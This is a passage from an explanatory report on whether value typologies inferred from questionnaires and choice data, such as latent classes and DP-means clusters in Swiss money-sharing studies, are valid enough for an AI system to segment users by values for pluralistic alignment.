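# Are latent value typologies valid enough for pluralistic alignment?

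## Value types, choice data and pluralistic alignment

A value typology sorts people into a small number of groups by what matters most to them. Researchers build typologies to describe populations, and a designer could also use one to decide how an AI system answers different people. Suppose two users ask an assistant whether it is wrong to move an ageing father into a care home to take a job abroad. The system has already put the first user in a group labelled "family and tradition" and the second in a group labelled "independence". It begins its answer to the first user with what children owe their parents and asks whether a relative could step in. It tells the second that a good care home is a reasonable choice and that a career matters too. Neither user mentioned duty or freedom, so the answers differ only because of the earlier sorting, and their quality depends on how good that sorting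 is.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* that users increasingly rely on language models for moral advice, and cite evidence that people see the models as comparable to expert ethicists.

### From answers to segments

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. People differ in how they rank these values. For example, most people care about both security and freedom but differ over which should give way when the two conflict. Attitudes and norms are narrower because they usually concern a particular action, object or situation.

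Researchers collect evidence about values mainly through questionnaires and choice data. Questionnaires ask for ratings, such as how important a goal is or how far the respondent agrees with a statement. Choice data record which option people picked when options conflicted. In the Moral Machine experiment, for example, participants decided whether an autonomous vehicle should harm its passengers or pedestrians. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes how other researchers trained AI models on those decisions to predict individual and group judgments. A respondent can rate everything as important, whereas choosing between conflicting options forces a trade-off. But people cannot choose a view that the researcher left off the list, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*.

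Neither kind of record shows a value directly. Researchers infer it from patterns in answers or choices, as a latent variable, which is one that cannot be observed. A latent variable can be a continuous factor, on which people differ by degree, as they do in height. It can also be categorical, with each category, or latent class, being a group whose members share the same probabilities of giving each answer or making each choice. In this report, a value type is a latent class, or a cluster found by another method, that researchers interpret as a group with a common pattern of values. A set of value types is a value typology. Because the sorting is uncertain, each person has a membership probability for each type, the estimated chance of belonging to it.

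A segment is a group of users for whom a system adapts its behaviour in the same way. It reflects a decision about how to treat people, whereas a type is a finding about them. A company could therefore have segments without types, for example by dividing its users by country.

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, provide a real case of choice data turned into groups. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to imagine a medical, financial or educational situation, and then to choose eleven times between two AI systems with different ethical features, such as privacy, transparency or fairness. Their statistical model (the next section explains how such models work) found four latent classes:

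- "privacy-centric", 13% of respondents
- "balanced moderates", 32%
- "ethically disengaged", 47%
- "safety conscious", 8%

The researchers chose the class labels, but each class is defined by its choice probabilities. The published estimates imply that a privacy-centric respondent would choose a system offering privacy over an otherwise identical one offering solidarity about 83% of the time, while an ethically disengaged respondent would be nearly equally likely to choose either.

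Age, gender, attitudes to AI and self-rated knowledge of AI did not significantly predict which class a respondent fell into. Country did, and so did the imagined situation, which was randomly assigned. The medical situation raised the probability of being in the safety-conscious class by about 7 percentage points relative to the average, and the financial one lowered it by about 6. Class membership therefore partly reflected the situation and not just the person, so a designer who applied a label from a medical app to a general assistant would also bring in the effect of the medical setting.

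The main alternative to a typology is a continuous value profile. It describes each person by where they fall on several dimensions, or by a short text that serves the same purpose, without assigning anyone to a group.

### Two theories of what people value

Most of the evidence on value types draws on one of two psychological theories. Moral foundations theory, which Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) set out in *Moral Foundations Theory*, traces moral judgment to a handful of concerns it considers universal: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (or sanctity). Each has a proposed origin in social life. For example, *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?* traces care to the need to protect children, fairness to the need to cooperate, and loyalty to the need to belong to a group. Researchers call care and fairness "individualising" because they protect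 individuals, and the other three "binding" because they hold groups together. The usual measure is the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which *Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations* describes as having two parts. One asks how relevant certain considerations are to the respondent's moral judgments, such as whether someone cared for a weak person. The other asks about statements, such as that all children need to learn respect for authority. A 2023 revision, the MFQ-2, has 36 items and covers six concerns. *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions* lists them, with separate scales for equality and proportionality (matching rewards to merit) in place of the single fairness scale. Researchers dispute how many foundations there are, and *Remapping the foundations of morality* found that the existing models of the original questionnaire fitted the data poorly.

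Schwartz's theory of basic values, which covers more than morality, names ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). The values are arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, have similar motives, and a person can pursue both at once. Opposite values tend to conflict, as when pursuing personal success gets in the way of helping others. Two dimensions summarise the circle. One runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism), and the other from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz,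 Cieciuch and colleagues note that Schwartz called the division into ten values "arbitrary" when he first presented the theory, because the motives shade into one another. They divided the same circle into 19 narrower values and could distinguish all 19 in data from ten countries.

Schwartz uses "motivational types" to mean kinds of values, though the phrase can be misread as kinds of people. Schmidt, Seddig and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Profile Analysis of Human Values*, looked for kinds of people among 41,293 respondents to the European Social Survey and settled on eight clusters. Two earlier studies of the same 21-item questionnaire, using other rounds of the survey, had settled on five. Such groups are worth looking for within countries because, according to *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), individuals differ substantially in their priorities, while the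 averages of most societies put the values in a similar order. A system that adapted only to each country's average values would miss much of this variation.

Both theories describe what people care about, but neither determines what people should do. Kierans and colleagues illustrate this using the value of care. A utilitarian who cares about harm adds up the harms to everyone affected, a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means regardless of the total harm, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do. All three could score high on the care scale yet want different advice about the father and the care home.

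### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. In one common method, people compare pairs of responses, developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores new responses, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this method fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. Studies that *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reviews suggest that the method also makes a model's outputs more uniform. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to design AI systems that serve people with different values instead of fitting one average.

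Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms, and later surveys have kept the division. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate it with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

- **Overton pluralism** presents the range of reasonable views. The answer covers expanding the scheme broadly, expanding it with exemptions, and keeping the current access rules.
- **Steerable pluralism** follows a stated perspective. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model reasons coherently from that priority.
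- **Distributional pluralism** matches a population. If half the residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model gives those answers in those proportions.

Each form of pluralistic alignment has a different risk. A model that presents a range of "reasonable" views creates false balance if that range is badly chosen. A model that matches a population's opinions repeats the harmful ones as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model by broad attributes can stereotype people and oversimplify their views.

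Segmentation belongs under steerable pluralism because the system conditions its answer on the values it ascribes to a group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also classes personalisation as steerable pluralism, and *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) does the same with customisation. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation for individuals as a neighbouring field, because predicting one user's preferences well does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Segmentation falls between pluralistic alignment and individual personalisation, since it applies a description of a group to one person.

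Sorensen and colleagues formally define a model as steerable with respect to a set of attributes if, given a query *x* and an attribute *a* from the set, its response faithfully reflects *a*. This definition does not cover the earlier step that segmentation adds, in which the system chooses *a* for the user. A perfectly steerable model can therefore serve a user badly if the system chooses the wrong attribute. For example, if each user in a group has a 0.6 probability of belonging to their assigned type, and those probabilities are accurate, about four in ten will get an answer meant for a different type.

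### The argument for segmentation

Giving everybody the same answer ignores real differences, but modeling each person separately takes more evidence than most users ever supply. Segmenting users into a few value types is a middle course. It is meant to pool what is known about similar people, so that a system needs only a handful of answers from a new user. This works only if six things are true.

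1. **The types are distinct groups.** People gather around a few patterns of values, and the lines between types are more than convenient cuts through a population that varies by degree.
2. **The underlying measures are sound.** The questions or choices capture the values they claim to capture, and the number of values is right.
3. **The measures hold across cultures.** This requires measurement invariance: a measure relates to what it measures in the same way in every group. Without it, equal scores in two countries can reflect different values.
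4. **The types hold across instruments.** A person whom one questionnaire places in a type lands in the matching type when another questionnaire, or a set of choices, does the sorting.
5. **The types hold over time.** This is a matter of test-retest stability, which is how closely a person's answers, scores or type agree when researchers measure again.
6. **The types predict what users want from a model, and do so better than the alternatives.**

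If all six hold, a designer can sort users into segments, adapt the model to each segment, and expect this to serve people better than a common answer would.

Even crude segments that are not natural kinds can be useful if they improve predictions, so an engineer might argue that only the sixth premise matters. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) found that clusters of people with similar value profiles predicted their ratings far better than the same number of demographic groups. But Wu and Bodhwani argue that a component that predicts people's comparisons well need not correspond to any stable value or social group. They call for checks on whether the component survives resampling of the data, generalises to new questions, and adds anything to simple descriptors or a few of the person's earlier answers. The assistant in the care-home case depends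 on these properties, and not only on accurate prediction for familiar questions. It reasons from a label such as "family and tradition" to a question the user has never answered, so it needs the label to be true.

The "alternatives" in the sixth premise also differ in strength. Demographic groups are a weak alternative. Stronger ones include a continuous value profile, a direct question to the user about what matters here, and an Overton-style answer that sets out the considerations on each side without sorting people into groups.

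### Why "valid enough" depends on the use

The polling organisation More in Common divides the British public into seven segments by social attitudes. It gave its quiz to several AI models and reported in *The seven segments and AI* that they all landed on the left, with ChatGPT and Gemini among the "Progressive Activists". A typology can serve this purpose even if people vary by degree rather than fall into distinct types, because a reader needs only a fair summary of where opinion lies. Comparing countries would also depend on the third premise, and tracking trends over the years would require the measures to keep the same meaning.

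Errors about individuals can also cancel out in a description of a population. If two value types are equally common and a quiz puts 30% of each in the other, the estimated shares are still correct at 50% each, but 30% of people are mislabeled. Wu and Bodhwani construct a more extreme example for models, in which humans in two equally large groups prefer an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups' probabilities matches the overall figure of 0.5 exactly but is wrong about both groups.

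When a system uses the type to decide how to treat one person, errors no longer cancel out across users, and a user with the wrong label bears the whole error. This use depends on all six premises, and it needs a high membership probability for the particular user as well as a good average across users. Carroll and colleagues have an intermediate use in mind, in which designers learn which ethical features to prioritize for a given country or application. A mistaken picture of the groups can then misdirect a whole product, but nobody has to decide which group a particular customer belongs to.

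The standard should also be higher when the segment is allowed to change more of the response. If it changes only the order in which the assistant presents the arguments about the father and the care home, a user placed in the wrong segment still sees all of them. If it removes some arguments, that user has no way of knowing what is missing and no reason to ask for it.

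## How value types are inferred from choices

Carroll and colleagues inferred the four groups of AI users from respondents' choices, without asking respondents which group they belonged to. They used a latent class choice model, which combines a simple account of how a person makes a single choice with the assumption that the population contains a few hidden classes.

### A model of one choice

The logit model converts the difference in appeal between two options into a probability of choosing each one. Economists call the appeal of an option its utility, U. If people always picked the option with the higher utility, a single odd choice would refute any theory of what they value. Real choices also reflect slips, moods and considerations that nobody measured, so the model adds a random amount to each utility. Under the standard assumption about how that random amount varies, the probability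 of choosing option X over option Y is:

P(X) = exp(σU(X)) / [exp(σU(X)) + exp(σU(Y))]

The parameter σ is the person's choice sensitivity. When σ is zero, the person picks at random, and when it is very large, they almost always pick the option with the higher utility. The probability of choosing an option depends only on σ times the difference in utility. A product of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1.4 gives 80%, and −0.85 gives 30%.

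Values enter through the formula for utility. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, had Swiss students choose between ways of dividing money with a stranger, and estimated the weight *w* that they put on the stranger's payoff:

U = (1 − *w*) × own payoff + *w* × other person's payoff

A selfish person has a *w* of zero. Someone with a *w* of 0.5 cares equally about both payoffs, and someone with a negative *w* would pay to make the other person poorer. In the full version, *w* can also depend on whether the chooser is ahead of or behind the other person, and on whether the other person has just treated the chooser kindly or unkindly.

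In one of these choices, a student could take 1,010 points and leave the other person 190, or take 730 and leave 470. The estimates for the group that the researchers call strongly altruistic are *w* = 0.463 and σ = 0.018, which imply a 41% chance of picking the second, more generous option. The estimates for the moderately altruistic group are *w* = 0.130 and σ = 0.032, which imply a chance of about 0.1%. A student who picks the generous option is therefore very unlikely to be a moderate altruist, but one who picks the selfish option could easily belong to either group.

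### From a record of choices to a membership probability

A latent class model assumes that the population contains a fixed number of classes, each with its own logit model. Since nobody knows in advance which class a person is in, the probability of that person's whole record is an average over the classes, weighted by their sizes π:

P(record) = π₁P₁(record) + π₂P₂(record) + …

Assuming that a person's choices are independent given their class, the probability of their record within that class is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the person belongs to the class, which is the class's share of the record's total probability across all classes.

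Suppose there are two equally common classes. People in the first choose the caring option with probability 0.8, and people in the second choose it with probability 0.3. Someone chooses it 4 times in 6:

- In the first class, such a record has probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2² = 0.0164.
- In the second class, it has probability 0.3⁴ × 0.7² = 0.0040.
- The membership probability for the first class is 0.0164 / (0.0164 + 0.0040), or about 0.80.

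Hard assignment puts each person in their most probable class and discards the probability. It would misclassify one in five people with this record. It would put people who chose the caring option 3 times in 6 in the second class, which would be wrong for almost one in three of them. The error rate across the whole population is only about 8%, because most people have more one-sided records.

Longer records make class membership more certain. Someone who chooses the caring option 8 times in 12 belongs to the first class with probability 0.94. The probability also depends on the sizes of the classes. If only 20% of the population belonged to the first class, the person with 4 caring choices in 6 would have a membership probability of 0.51. A typology built in one country could therefore mislabel people in another country that has the same types in different proportions.

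### Fitting the classes

The example took the classes' choice probabilities as given, but in practice researchers have to estimate them. To do so, they need to know who is in each class, which they work out from those same probabilities. They usually solve this problem with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts from a guess and alternates between estimating class membership and estimating choice probabilities.

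In a tiny hypothetical dataset, three people choose the caring option 5, 4 and 1 times out of 6. The starting guess is the pair of equal classes above, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3.

1. **Assign people.** The membership probabilities for the first class come out at 0.97, 0.80 and 0.01.
2. **Re-estimate the classes.** Each person counts towards each class in proportion to their membership probability, so the second person counts as 0.80 of a member of the first class and 0.20 of a member of the second. The new choice probabilities are 0.76 and 0.26, and the first class now makes up 59% of the population.
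3. **Repeat.** The new estimates give new membership probabilities, and the cycle continues until the numbers stop changing.

The model's fit to the data never gets worse from one round to the next, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that fits better than similar ones without being the best overall. Bruhin and colleagues warn that the likelihood, the measure of fit that the algorithm improves, can have several peaks. Researchers therefore often run the algorithm from many different starting guesses.

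### Choosing the number of classes

Researchers have to specify how many classes the algorithm should fit. Adding a class almost always improves the fit, even when the extra class captures only noise, so they need a criterion other than fit to choose the number.

Information criteria penalize a model for every extra parameter. The two best known are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), and the BIC's penalty grows with sample size. Bruhin and colleagues cite work showing that the AIC tends to pick too many classes and that the BIC also performs weakly in simulations of this kind of problem.

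They preferred the normalised entropy criterion, which measures how cleanly the model sorts people into classes. Entropy here is the uncertainty in the membership probabilities. A person whom the model places with certainty adds nothing, the person with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 adds 0.49, and a person split evenly between two classes adds 0.69. The criterion divides the total entropy by the improvement in fit over a single-class model, and lower values are better.

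The number of types depended on the criterion used to choose it. In the students' first session, going from three types to four improved the fit by about 325 points on the scale that the AIC and BIC use. The penalty for the six extra parameters was 12 points under the AIC and at most 59 under the BIC, so four types would have scored better than three on both. Three types scored best on the entropy criterion and gave clean, repeatable groups. With four, the model split the moderate altruists in two, and the estimates changed significantly when the same students came back three months later. With two, it did not identify a small group who would pay to make better-off people poorer.

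The entropy criterion also cannot show whether one class would have been enough, because it compares each model with the single-class model. Bruhin and colleagues addressed that separately by checking which choices the single-class model failed to explain. In that model, the average student valued other people's payoffs positively and so should never have paid to reduce them, yet up to 20% of students did so in some of the choices. This is good evidence that students differ, but they could differ by degree rather than fall into distinct types.

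The last test is interpretability, which depends on the researcher's judgement. A class that mixes generous and selfish people may satisfy a statistical criterion and still be useless for describing values or acting on them.

### Three types among Swiss residents

Some of the best evidence for types in choice data comes from *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2023). The researchers surveyed 1,731 people who were broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland in age, gender and region. Participants divided money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. The researchers paid out one randomly drawn decision per participant, so being generous cost real money.

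Each participant made 12 choices, each among seven ways to split money with a stranger. In some choices, giving up money made the stranger richer. For example, the splits ranged from 850 points for the participant and 550 for the stranger to 650 and 950, with 750 each in the middle. In others, giving up money made the stranger poorer. For example, the splits ranged from 850 and 950 to 650 and 550, again with 750 each in the middle. Anyone who chose the equal split over the 850 and 950 split gave up 100 points and left the stranger with 200 fewer. This second kind of choice separates people who want equality from people who want to help, since both may give up money in the first kind.

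The researchers sorted people with a clustering algorithm called DP-means, which needs no formula for utility. It treats each person as a point in a space with 12 dimensions, one for each choice, and works as follows:

1. Start with one cluster, centred on the average of everyone's choices.
2. Go through the people one by one. If someone is farther than a set distance from every existing centre, start a new cluster at that person's position. Otherwise, put them in the nearest cluster.
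3. Move each centre to the average of its members, and repeat until nobody changes cluster.

In DP-means, the researcher sets a distance threshold instead of the number of clusters, and a lower threshold produces more clusters. Unlike a latent class model, DP-means assigns each participant to a single type without estimating a membership probability.

Fehr and colleagues ran the algorithm separately on four datasets. Two came from the same 467 people, whom they surveyed in 2017 and again in 2020. The others came from 348 people who took part only in 2017 and 916 who took part only in 2020. The same three types appeared in all four.

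| Type | Typical behaviour | Same people, 2017 | Same people, 2020 | 2017 only | 2020 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality averse | Equalises payoffs, even by making the stranger poorer | 48% | 45% | 54% | 46% |
| Altruistic | Pays to help a stranger who is worse off, but not to harm one who is better off | 42% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| Predominantly selfish | Takes the most for themselves | 10% | 16% | 17% | 24% |

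Comparing different numbers of clusters supports the choice of three. With two, the algorithm merged people who behave very differently, and most of the selfish people joined the inequality-averse cluster in the 2017 survey of the 467 people but the altruistic one in the 2020 survey. With four, the extra cluster contained only 1, 9 and 1 people in three of the datasets, and in the fourth dataset it split the inequality-averse type. A fifth cluster either stayed almost empty or divided an existing type. Moving from two clusters to three reduced people's average squared distance from their cluster's centre by 0.12 to 0.24, while adding a fourth reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

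Fehr and colleagues then tested whether the types could predict new choices. They used the original 12 choices to estimate utility formulas for one average person, each of the three types and each individual. In the new choices, the equal split was no longer in the middle of the range. Someone who wanted equality should now move to one end, so repeating the earlier answer would often be a mistake. The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the exact split, out of seven, that the person had chosen. Random guessing would be correct about 14% of the time.

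The three-type model had hit rates of 66.5% to 72.5% across the four datasets, and the individual models had hit rates of 67.9% to 70.4%. The three-type model did slightly better in the two datasets from 2017, and the individual models did slightly better in the two from 2020. The model of one average person did worse in all four, by 7 or 8 percentage points in 2017 and by 15 to 18 points in 2020.

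This result favours segmentation, at least for this task. Twelve choices give a noisy picture of one person, and pooling people with similar records removes some of the noise. The individual models already did some pooling, because the estimation method pulled unusual people's estimates towards the sample average, but they still did no better. Good prediction alone does not show that the types exist as separate groups.

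The researchers also trained gradient-boosted trees, a standard machine-learning method, on the same 12 choices without any theory of what people wanted. The trees reproduced those choices almost perfectly but predicted the new ones correctly only 28% to 33% of the time. Even the model of a single average person did considerably better. Most of the ability to predict unfamiliar choices therefore came from the utility formula's theory of how people weigh payoffs, and the types added to it. A designer who has only a label such as "altruistic", without such a theory, has much less basis for responding when a user asks something new.

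### Three other types among Swiss students

Bruhin and colleagues also found three types, but different ones. They recruited 200 students from two universities in Zurich in February 2010, and 174 returned in May. In each session, the students made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money. In 78 of these, they had to imagine that the other person had first done something kind or unkind, such as accepting a lower payoff so that the student would get more. The researchers dropped 14 students whose choices were too inconsistent to model, which left 160.

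- **Strong altruists**, about 40% of the students, would pay 86 cents to give the other person a dollar when they were ahead, and 19 cents when they were behind.
- **Moderate altruists**, about half, would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind.
- **Behindness-averse students**, about 10%, would pay to make the other person poorer when that person was ahead of them, and otherwise behaved selfishly.

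No selfish type appeared. Simulations indicated that the method would have found one if it had existed.

The second session included different kinds of games, where choices are harder to predict than in new splits of money. In ten trust games, another player could give the student control of a larger sum, and the student then decided whether to share it at a cost that varied between games. Personality, cognitive ability, age, gender, income and field of study together explained 5.9% of the variation in whether students shared. Adding predictions based on the three types raised this to 34.9%, and adding individual estimates as well raised it only to 37.4%. In games where students could pay to reward or punish another player, the corresponding figures were 3.5%, 26.7% and 30.2%.

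Some of the predictions failed. According to their estimates, behindness-averse students should never have repaid trust, but they did so about as often as moderate altruists. Neither altruistic type should have punished anyone, but both punished players who had taken 900 points and left them 300 when an equal split was available. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that these games made kindness and unkindness more obvious than the original choices had. A type can predict behavior well on average but fail in situations that bring out a motive the original choices barely involved.

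### Stable types and stable people

A type stays the same size if as many people leave it as join it, so stable sizes do not show that individuals keep their labels.

Bruhin and colleagues found that 121 of the 160 students (76%) were in the same type after three months. The share was 84% for moderate altruists, 74% for strong altruists and 47% (9 of 19) for behindness-averse students. Shuffling the students at random among types of these sizes would have left about 41% with the same label, so 76% is far better than chance. Still, about one label in four no longer applied after three months, and that share may be higher among all students, since the researchers had already removed the most inconsistent ones.

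These changes happened even though almost every student had a membership probability close to 0 or 1 in each session. This can happen because a membership probability only compares how well the given classes fit a person's choices. Suppose someone in the earlier two-class example picked the caring option 72 times in 120. That rate of 0.6 fits neither class well, but the model would put the person in the first class with a probability above 0.999 because the second class fits even worse. With enough choices, small differences in fit add up to near-certainty. A high membership probability therefore does not show that the label describes the person well or that it will last.

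For the 467 Swiss residents who took part twice, Fehr and colleagues report the size of each type in each year but not how many people kept the same type. The inequality-averse type went from 225 to 211 people, the altruistic type from 196 to 181, and the selfish type from 46 to 75. At least 29 people must therefore have changed type, so at most 94% kept theirs, but the same sizes would be possible even if everyone had changed type. The claim that the three types are "strikingly stable over time" therefore holds for the kinds of behaviour and roughly for their sizes, but the sizes don't show whether a resident labelled altruistic in 2017 was still altruistic in 2020.

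### Why the two studies found different types

The inferred types depend partly on who participates. In *The Missing Type*, Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024) gave the same task to 815 Swiss residents in 2017 (apparently that year's survey participants) and to 65 students in 2018, and clustered both groups' choices with DP-means. Among the residents, 51% were inequality averse, 34% altruistic and 15% selfish. Among the students, 41% were altruistic and 55% selfish, and the inequality-averse type was missing. If the students had resembled the residents, 20 to 30 of them should have mostly chosen equal payoffs, but only one did.

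Age seems to explain much of the gap. Among the residents, the estimated dislike of being behind was about three times as strong in people aged 65 and over as in those aged 18 to 25. Students disliked being behind less than other people their age, while income made no clear difference. These are correlations at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether people change as they age or whether generations differ. Either way, a typology built from young, educated early users of a product could leave out the most common type in the population.

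But Epper and colleagues recruited their students from the same two universities as Bruhin and colleagues, and more than half of them were selfish, while the earlier study found no selfish type at all. The difference probably comes from the task. In the 12-choice task, helping was free in one choice and otherwise cost at least 20 cents for each dollar the other person received. Moderate altruists would pay at most 15 cents on average, so they would usually have kept the money and looked selfish. The earlier task included cheaper ways to help, so it could distinguish slight generosity from none. Bruhin and colleagues note that many studies with a "selfish" type may have missed this low-cost altruism. When they reclassified 92 Austrian students from another experiment, about 30% fitted the description of moderate altruists, although the original analysis had found that 49% of the sample behaved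 consistently with selfishness.

Whether people were offered an equal split also mattered. The 12-choice task always included one, whereas the students in the earlier study always chose between two unequal splits. In an older experiment that Bruhin and colleagues cite, 71% of people preferred a split of 10 and 10 to taking 17 and leaving 3. When the fairer option became 9 for themselves and 11 for the other person, only 33% chose it. People who care about equality may be unable to show it if no equal split is offered.

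The studies also used different statistical methods, and kindness and unkindness played different roles in the choices. No single experiment separates all of these causes. Still, the comparison shows that the finding of "three types" depends on the population, the options and the method. Finding three types twice is weak support for a typology when the types differ.

### From sharing money to moral values

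How people share money shows whether they will give up some of it for someone else, and whether they care more about helping or about equality. In moral foundations theory, these are aspects of care and fairness. The choices have no bearing on loyalty, authority or purity, because the other person is an anonymous stranger with no group, rank or history. In Schwartz's theory, the choices involve a trade-off between concern for others and self-interest, and reveal almost nothing about where people fall between openness and conservation.

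Even within fairness, the coverage is narrow. Participants divided money that neither person had earned, so they did not have to consider who deserved it. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025) reviews a large literature and concludes that most people have some concern for others' payoffs and only a minority are purely selfish. It also discusses how merit, luck and equality of opportunity affect how people want to share. Someone who insists on equal shares of a windfall might accept unequal shares of a wage, and the types above would not reveal this.

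Some evidence comes from outside Switzerland. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study of 3,500 people in Germany, about two thirds of whom disliked inequality whether they had more or less than others. Fehr and colleagues leave open whether the same types would appear in other countries.

A designer would have to extrapolate a long way from the money task to the question about the father and the care home. That question involves a parent instead of a stranger, and giving up a career instead of a few francs. A strong altruist in the money task might think that the son or daughter should stay, or that a good care home would look after the father perfectly well. The types have passed tests of how well they predict other decisions about money, but those tests don't measure how well they would predict answers to this question.

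## Whether the types are distinct groups or parts of a continuum

The methods in the previous section return groups whether or not the population contains distinct ones. For example, a latent class model set to three classes will find three in almost any set of answers. Finding groups is therefore weak evidence for the first premise, that people cluster around a few distinct patterns of values. If people differ only by degree, "family and tradition" and "independence" label the two ends of a scale, and many users fall near the middle, where neither label fits.

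### Two models with the same covariances

A hypothetical questionnaire has six items about duty to one's family, with answers standardised so that each item has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance of two items measures how strongly high scores on one go with high scores on the other, and for standardised items it equals the correlation. In this example, it is 0.36 for every pair of items.

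A continuous factor would explain this. People feel family duty to different degrees, and each item has a loading of 0.6 on this factor, so someone one unit higher on the factor scores 0.6 higher on the item on average. Any two items then have a covariance of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The factor also accounts for 0.36 of each item's variance, and the other 0.64 is specific to that item.

Two latent classes would explain the covariance just as well. Suppose half the population averages +0.6 on every item and the other half averages −0.6. Within each half, the items are unrelated and each has a variance of 0.64. Two items then covary only because the halves differ, and their covariance is again 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Each item's total variance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, as before. A researcher who had only the covariances could not tell whether the population contained two groups or none.

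More generally, for any model with *k* factors, there is a model with *k* + 1 classes that implies the same covariances. *On the Arbitrary Nature of Latent Variables* (1994), a book chapter by Molenaar and von Eye, is a standard reference for this result. The result holds because two points define a line, three define a plane, and so on, so the averages of *k* + 1 classes can vary in *k* dimensions, as many as *k* factors need. For instance, three equally sized classes whose averages form an equilateral triangle can imply the same covariances as two independent factors. If five factors account for the covariances among people's answers to the MFQ, so do six classes with suitable averages.

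Short records of choices can be even less informative. In the earlier example of six choices between a caring option and another one, people's probability of choosing the caring option might vary smoothly, with every value from 0 to 1 equally common and no distinct groups. Another population might have four classes, which choose the caring option with probabilities of about 7%, 33%, 67% and 93% and make up about 17%, 33%, 33% and 17% of people. With the unrounded figures, every possible record of six choices has exactly the same probability in both populations. Telling them apart would therefore require more choices per person, however many people were surveyed.

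Classes can therefore be a convenient way to approximate a smooth curve. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) discuss a sketch that researchers often cite when they use class models to study how behaviour develops over time. It uses a few vertical bars to approximate a continuous distribution. Each bar's position shows a class's average, and its height shows the class's share of the population. The bars need not represent real groups, but Sterba et al. observe that researchers often want to interpret the classes as literal subpopulations.

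### What can tell the two apart

The two explanations of the family-duty items imply different distributions of people's average scores on the six items. If the factor follows a normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve), these averages form a single hump. Under the two-class model, they form two humps, centred on +0.6 and −0.6, with a dip between them.

The humps are visible only when the items separate the classes well. If the class averages were +0.3 and −0.3, which corresponds to a loading of 0.3, the two classes would blur into a single hump. So a single hump does not rule out groups, although two clear humps would be good evidence for them.

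Estimation methods that use the whole distribution can also distinguish types from a continuum. Maximum likelihood, the usual method, chooses the parameters under which the observed answers are most probable. According to *On the Relation Between the Linear Factor Model and the Latent Profile Model* (2011), when the data come from one normally distributed factor, a two-class model fitted this way reproduces the variances of the items but underestimates their covariances. If items still correlate within a class, then, the model may have divided a continuum into types. But a researcher can also respond to these correlations by adding classes until they fade, which improves the fit but divides a population that varies by degree into even more types.

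### Skewed data and the four personality types

Even a method that uses the whole distribution can find classes that do not exist when the data are skewed, meaning that they have a longer tail on one side. A sum of several normal distributions can have that shape, though a single one cannot. For example, if 80% of people belong to a class centred on 0 and 20% to a class centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, the total is a single hump with a longer tail on the right. A model built from normal classes will therefore fit a skewed population better with two or three classes than with one, even if the population contains no groups. Criteria such as the BIC then favour the extra classes, and more strongly as the sample grows, because a large sample makes even slight asymmetry detectable.

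Ratings of values are likely to have this problem. Most people call care and fairness important, and the rating scale stops at "extremely important", so answers pile up near the top.

A dispute about personality shows how hard it is to rule out such effects. Psychologists usually describe personality with the "Big Five" dimensions: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. In 2018 Gerlach, Farb, Revelle and Amaral reported four personality types in questionnaire data from more than 1.5 million people. According to Ones and Wiernik's *On "New" Personality Types* (2019), Gerlach's team fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the five scores, and the best fit by conventional criteria had 13 clusters. Knowing that such methods produce spurious clusters, the team compared each one with randomised data and kept only those where people were packed more densely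 than chance would predict. Nine of the 13 failed this test. Of the remaining four, two appeared in all four datasets and two appeared in three.

The four remaining clusters were "average", "role model", "reserved" and "self-centred". Revelle, one of the researchers, described them as "lumps in the batter". Their centres were close together, all within one standard deviation of the population average on every trait. On conscientiousness, the average role model scored 0.78 and the average self-centred person −0.44, a gap of 1.22 standard deviations. If conscientiousness varied as much within each cluster as in the population, about 27% of self-centred people would score closer to the average role model than to the average self-centred person.

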